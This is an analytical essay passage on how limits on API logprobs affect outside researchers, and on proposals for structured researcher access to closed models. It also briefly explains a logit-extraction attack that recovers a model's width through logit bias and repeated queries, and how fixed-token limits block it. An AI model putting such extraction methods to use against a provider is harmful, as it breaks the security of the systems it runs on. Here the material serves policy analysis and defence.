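Limits on logprobs affect researchers who study a model from outside, through the probabilities it gives to text they choose. The limits have little direct effect on interpretability researchers who examine a model's internal activations, because that work needs the model's weights, which commercial APIs never supplied.

A simple example is a grammar test that compares the probability of "are" with that of "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) applies such comparisons to other fields, using surprisal, which is the logprob with its sign reversed. It suggests repeated sampling as a less efficient substitute on closed models. The loss of efficiency is severe for unlikely words, since a token with a probability of 0.1 percent appears only about once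 in 1,000 replies.

Other researchers use probabilities to find which parts of a prompt influence a model's decision. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email assistant that finds the right address in a trusted directory and a wrong one in an untrusted note. The assistant may choose the right address and still be influenced by the note. To detect this, the researchers divide the information in each task into eight pieces and measure the probability of a given action under all 256 combinations. They could do this only on open models. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, they had to make the model choose between fixed options, and this cruder test distinguished strong from weak influence only on GPT-4o mini.

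OpenAI's 2023 restriction on the echo option had already made such work harder. The later withdrawals also affect tools for reading model outputs closely. *LLMbench* (2026), which displays replies from different models side by side, can show token probabilities for some models but not for others, including Claude.

### When limited or open access is enough

A cap on the number of logprobs can be almost harmless. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had three open models judge whether solutions to maths problems were correct, and ranked the solutions by the probability of "yes". Using only the top 20 logprobs changed the AUC of this ranking by at most 0.00009. "Yes" and "no" were both missing from the top 20 in at most 7 of 4,883 cases. Gulati and Wunder did not test a cap of five.

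Removing logprobs entirely did far more damage. When the ranking used only the model's yes or no, the AUC for Qwen2.5 7B on school-level maths problems fell from 0.873 to 0.582. A cap on the number of logprobs returned also hinders methods that depend on less likely tokens. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to detect a hidden watermark in a model. The detector uses the 40 most likely tokens, twice as many as commercial APIs typically return.

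Researchers who run an open-weight model themselves avoid these limits. They can read every logit and keep the same version for as long as they need it. For studying how language models work in general, or whether a new method works at all, this is often better than any commercial API. Researchers who pay a company to host the model lose part of this advantage, because the company may change it. Of the 37 suspected changes that logprob tracking found, 34 were in open-weight models.

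Open models are a poor substitute for studying a particular closed model. Researchers cannot learn from Llama whether GPT-6 Astra changed last week, or how far to trust its answers about a patient. Results may not carry over even between models from the same company. Hsiao found that the better source of confidence scores changed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2. The 98 percent recovery in the one-bit study comes from models with at most 9 billion parameters, and larger commercial models might behave differently.

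Closed models would still pose problems for researchers if APIs returned more logprobs. Michaelov and colleagues point out that commercial products may combine a language model with hidden instructions, filters and search tools, so outsiders cannot tell which part caused a result. Companies also retire old versions. Researchers found large differences between the answers of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, but nobody can repeat the comparison because OpenAI no longer offers either version.

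## Proposals to give researchers more access than the public

Companies could withhold logprobs from the public and still give them to researchers they trust. This is a form of structured access, which gives selected outsiders defined kinds of access to a closed model under conditions meant to prevent misuse. Most proposals for structured access cover far more than logprobs. One of the most detailed came out in October 2023, five months before the extraction attack became public.

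### What researchers said they needed

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) distinguishes five kinds of access to a model. Sampling means sending prompts and reading the output, which can include logits and probabilities as well as text, so logprobs fall under this kind of access, the shallowest of the five. Fine-tuning means training the model further. Inspecting means looking at the model's weights and internal activations, and modifying means changing them, for example by switching off part of the network to see what it contributes. The fifth kind is access to background information and materials, such as the model's size, its training data or versions saved during training.

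Bucknall and Trager examined 66 papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what safety researchers use. Of the 37 company papers, 26 studied models their authors could access internally, compared with one of the 18 academic papers. Ten of the other academic papers used open-source models, five used APIs and two used a mixture. Researchers who test how models handle unusual or hostile inputs made notable use of logits and probabilities, but the sample included only seven such papers.

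The papers are weak evidence of what outsiders need, because the search began with publications from five AI developers and safety labs, then added papers that cited them. Published papers also leave out projects that researchers abandoned for lack of access. The interviews partly fill this gap, since seven interviewees, all primarily academics, said that access often decided whether they could pursue a project.

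Bucknall and Trager recommend that companies build research APIs that return output logits, at least to trusted researchers on relevant projects. Researchers need them to calculate standard measures of how well a model predicts a text. The most sensitive access would require more trust, perhaps backed by a confidentiality agreement. A board separate from the company's own research could weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each project.

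This recommendation looks riskier since the attack. If every reply included logits for the whole vocabulary, a researcher could find that a model is 2,048 wide with slightly more than 2,048 requests, instead of about a million. Bucknall and Trager would have a company tell the most trusted researchers a model's size anyway, provided they kept it secret. With these researchers, the company would rely on the confidentiality agreement, not the design of the API, to protect that information.

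### Proposals since the attack

In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) also call for access to output logits. They acknowledge that researchers had used logits to identify a model's top layer, but no others. Their main concern is who decides which researchers get access. They want an independent body to vet applicants, possibly within an existing organisation such as the US National Science Foundation.

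If such a body could only make recommendations, companies would still make the final decision. Harrington and Vermeulen therefore suggest that a legal requirement may be necessary. They point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives vetted researchers a route to data from very large online platforms, as a model. A platform can refuse only if it lacks the data, or if access would create significant weaknesses in its security or its protection of confidential information. Under a similar rule for AI companies, a company could still cite the extraction attack as grounds for refusing access to logits.

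Later work focuses on evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to giving these evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code does not specify what that includes. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access and matches each to a standard in the Code.

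| Level | Main kinds of model access | Matching standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Text, written reasoning, versions without safety training | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | AL1 plus logprobs, fine-tuning and a choice of sampling methods | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | AL2 plus full logits, activations and gradients | "More innovative" |

Logprobs would help evaluators get precise results from fewer samples. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of answering each of 100 test questions correctly. If evaluators ask each question once, chance alone gives the score a standard error of 5 percentage points. Reading the probability of each correct answer would give them the 50 percent figure without that error. This could matter when time is short. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

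Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 the minimum under the Code, though they acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation. On their reading, a company could comply without returning any logprobs. They describe AL2 as "clearly within reach" because they think it unlikely to pose significant security risks and expect existing safeguards to handle most of the remaining risks. As evidence that AL2 matches the state of the art, they cite features that companies had already offered, including OpenAI's logprobs in 2023. When their paper appeared, however, OpenAI did not return logprobs from models that were reasoning.

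The boundary between AL2 and AL3 is also a poor guide to the risk of extraction. Logprobs for the whole vocabulary would be about as useful to an attacker as full logits, because the two differ only by one constant per prompt. The risk depends more on how many tokens' logprobs or logits a researcher can see, which the levels do not specify.

RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, studied how to secure third-party access to AI models, with support from Google. Its report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. It uses the same three levels but places logits at AL2. It rates querying a model as a medium risk for model theft and reading its internals as a high risk. The rating for queries covers text, reasoning and logits together, so it does not show how much risk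 logits add.

*Model access for third-parties*, a July 2026 forum post (Nardo, 2026), argues that outside safety researchers and auditors should have the same access as companies' own employees, but does not mention logprobs or logits. Nardo's main worry is that companies will keep their best models for internal use, leaving outsiders without tools that could speed up their work. One commenter replied that people who study models have different needs, and listed fine-tuning, access to internals and the ability to write the start of a model's reply, but not logprobs.

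### What companies have offered outsiders

Harrington and Vermeulen compared researcher programmes in August 2024 and found that the main benefit was free or cheaper use of ordinary APIs. OpenAI offered credits. Anthropic offered $1,000 in credits for its standard models, without fine-tuning or any exemption from its usage policy. Google had no programme of its own. The comparison lists no extra outputs, such as logits, for any of the three. The companies may have changed their terms since.

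When an API no longer returns logprobs, researchers can spend credits on repeated sampling to estimate the probabilities instead. If each probability takes 120 requests to estimate, a study of 1,000 questions needs 120,000 requests. A $1,000 grant would cover them only if each request cost about 0.8 cents or less.

Companies have sometimes given outsiders access that the public could not buy. For a public event at the DEF CON security conference in 2023, Anthropic, Cohere, Google and OpenAI supplied test APIs that had high usage limits and did not ban users for inappropriate prompts. A commenter on Nardo's post recalled that OpenAI had freely shared the base version of GPT-4, before it was trained as an assistant. In February 2026, OpenAI launched a programme that gives vetted security researchers more permissive models. Another commenter noted that METR, which tests models for dangerous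 abilities, had reported "railfree" access to GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. These outsiders got different models or fewer restrictions, and none of the accounts mention logprobs.

METR is in a different position from most academics. Auditors who work with a company often see models before release, under strict confidentiality, and test for risks that the company also wants to understand. Academics choose their own questions, usually study released models and need to publish their results. Charnock and colleagues describe the Code's access terms as being for people who evaluate severe risks, so the terms would not help a medical researcher who wants to know whether a model is overconfident about its diagnoses.

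### The least access a calibration study needs

Such a researcher could manage with much less than full logits. Suppose a university team wants to measure a closed model's calibration on 2,000 medical questions, each with four answers labelled A to D. The team needs only the probabilities of those four tokens. The company could approve the tokens in advance, return probabilities only for them, disable logit bias and cap the number of requests. The table compares this with the original attack on a model with a width of 2,048.

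| | Calibration study | Extraction attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 2,000 | Slightly more than 2,048 |
| Tokens seen for each prompt | The same 4 | Slightly more than 2,048 |
| Numbers obtained | 8,000 | About 4.2 million |
| Logit bias | No | Yes |
| Requests | 2,000 | About 1 million |

The two use almost the same number of prompts, so the cap alone would not protect a company that returned every logit. The limit on tokens matters more because four logits can vary in at most four independent ways. The team would never see evidence of a width above four, however many prompts it sent.

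This protection works only if the four tokens stay fixed. If a team could name four new tokens in each request, it could work through the whole vocabulary, much as attackers once did with logit bias. With fixed tokens, attackers would have to get approval for more than 512 projects, each with a different set of four, and run the same prompts in all of them. An approved team might still learn minor details, such as the number format of the logits.

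Reasoning models make the study harder. Suppose a model concludes "A" in seven runs out of ten and "B" in the other three, and gives its final answer a probability of 99 percent each time. The logprob from a single run would suggest near-certainty, although the model picks "A" only about 70 percent of the time. The team would have to ask each question repeatedly, and in a case like this logprobs would add little to a count of the answers. At 20 runs per question, the team would need 40,000 requests, still far fewer than the attack requires.

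Some research cannot be done with such limited access. For example, to check whether a company has retrained a model's last layer, Finlayson and colleagues use the same pattern in the logits that an attacker wants to recover. To allow this check, a company would have to trust the researchers with that information or run the check for them.

### Practical objections

Giving researchers extra access creates another target for thieves. Hurel and colleagues cite an August 2025 case in which attackers stole access tokens for a Salesloft chatbot and used them to take large amounts of data from Salesforce customers. They also cite Meta's LLaMA model, which appeared in full on a file-sharing network after Meta gave it to approved researchers in 2023. An API avoids this kind of leak because the weights stay on the company's servers. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, monitoring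 for unusual activity and access that expires automatically to guard against stolen credentials. A thief with the calibration study's credentials could get only four probabilities per request, and only until the team reached its cap.

It is harder to prevent companies from choosing their own critics. Anthropic, for example, donated API credits to a US government research programme, but Harrington and Vermeulen found that the donation excluded research on Claude. They also cite earlier work reporting a "strong impression" that contact with OpenAI's employees helped applicants get into its programmes. An independent board could make selection fairer, but a company could overrule the board unless it had a legal duty to accept its decisions.

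Special access may also make outsiders cautious about what they say. In the discussion of the forum post, Nardo thought METR had a good reason to keep any special access private, because other groups might start asking companies for the same access. Another commenter objected that outsiders should not argue on the companies' behalf.

Other researchers may be unable to check results that depend on special access. Harrington and Vermeulen also warn that a company could provide a slightly different model through a research API. The calibration study's team could reduce both problems by publishing its questions and all 8,000 probabilities. Anyone could then ask the public model some of the questions repeatedly and count the answers. Checking 50 questions at 120 requests each would take 6,000 requests and should reveal any large differences. This works only while the company still offers the same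 version, so Bucknall and Trager are right to ask that older versions remain available.

Approval can also take too long. In 2024, OpenAI took four to six weeks to process applications, and Anthropic reviewed them once a month. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so a six-week wait would have taken up more than half of that time. Harrington and Vermeulen suggest giving researchers who monitor models continuing access instead of approving each project separately. They also describe a proposal to give several outside organisations their own API keys. Each organisation would authorise researchers in its network and take responsibility for misuse.

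All of this takes staff time, and Charnock and colleagues accept that companies may lack people with the right experience. They suggest common standards to shorten negotiations and a single contact person for evaluators. Limited access like that in the calibration study should cost less than a full research API. OpenAI already returns logprobs for GPT-6 Sol when reasoning is off, so for that model it would mainly need to restrict an existing feature. Vetting applicants would still cost money, but a company could use a simpler process when a project can reveal so little.

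### Models that may not need vetting

Companies could avoid these problems for open-weight models and those behind the frontier by making logprobs public, as Chauvin suggests. The case is clearest for open-weight models, because hiding logprobs does not protect a last layer that anyone can download and read.

Closed models behind the frontier are less clear-cut, because an older model may share design details with a newer one that the company wants to protect. But these secrets can lose their value. Carlini and colleagues, for example, published the widths of ada and babbage after OpenAI had retired both models. A company could make a model's logprobs public after replacing it, if it keeps the old version available. Researchers could then test methods and repeat each other's experiments without applying for access, though they would still need special access to study the newest models.
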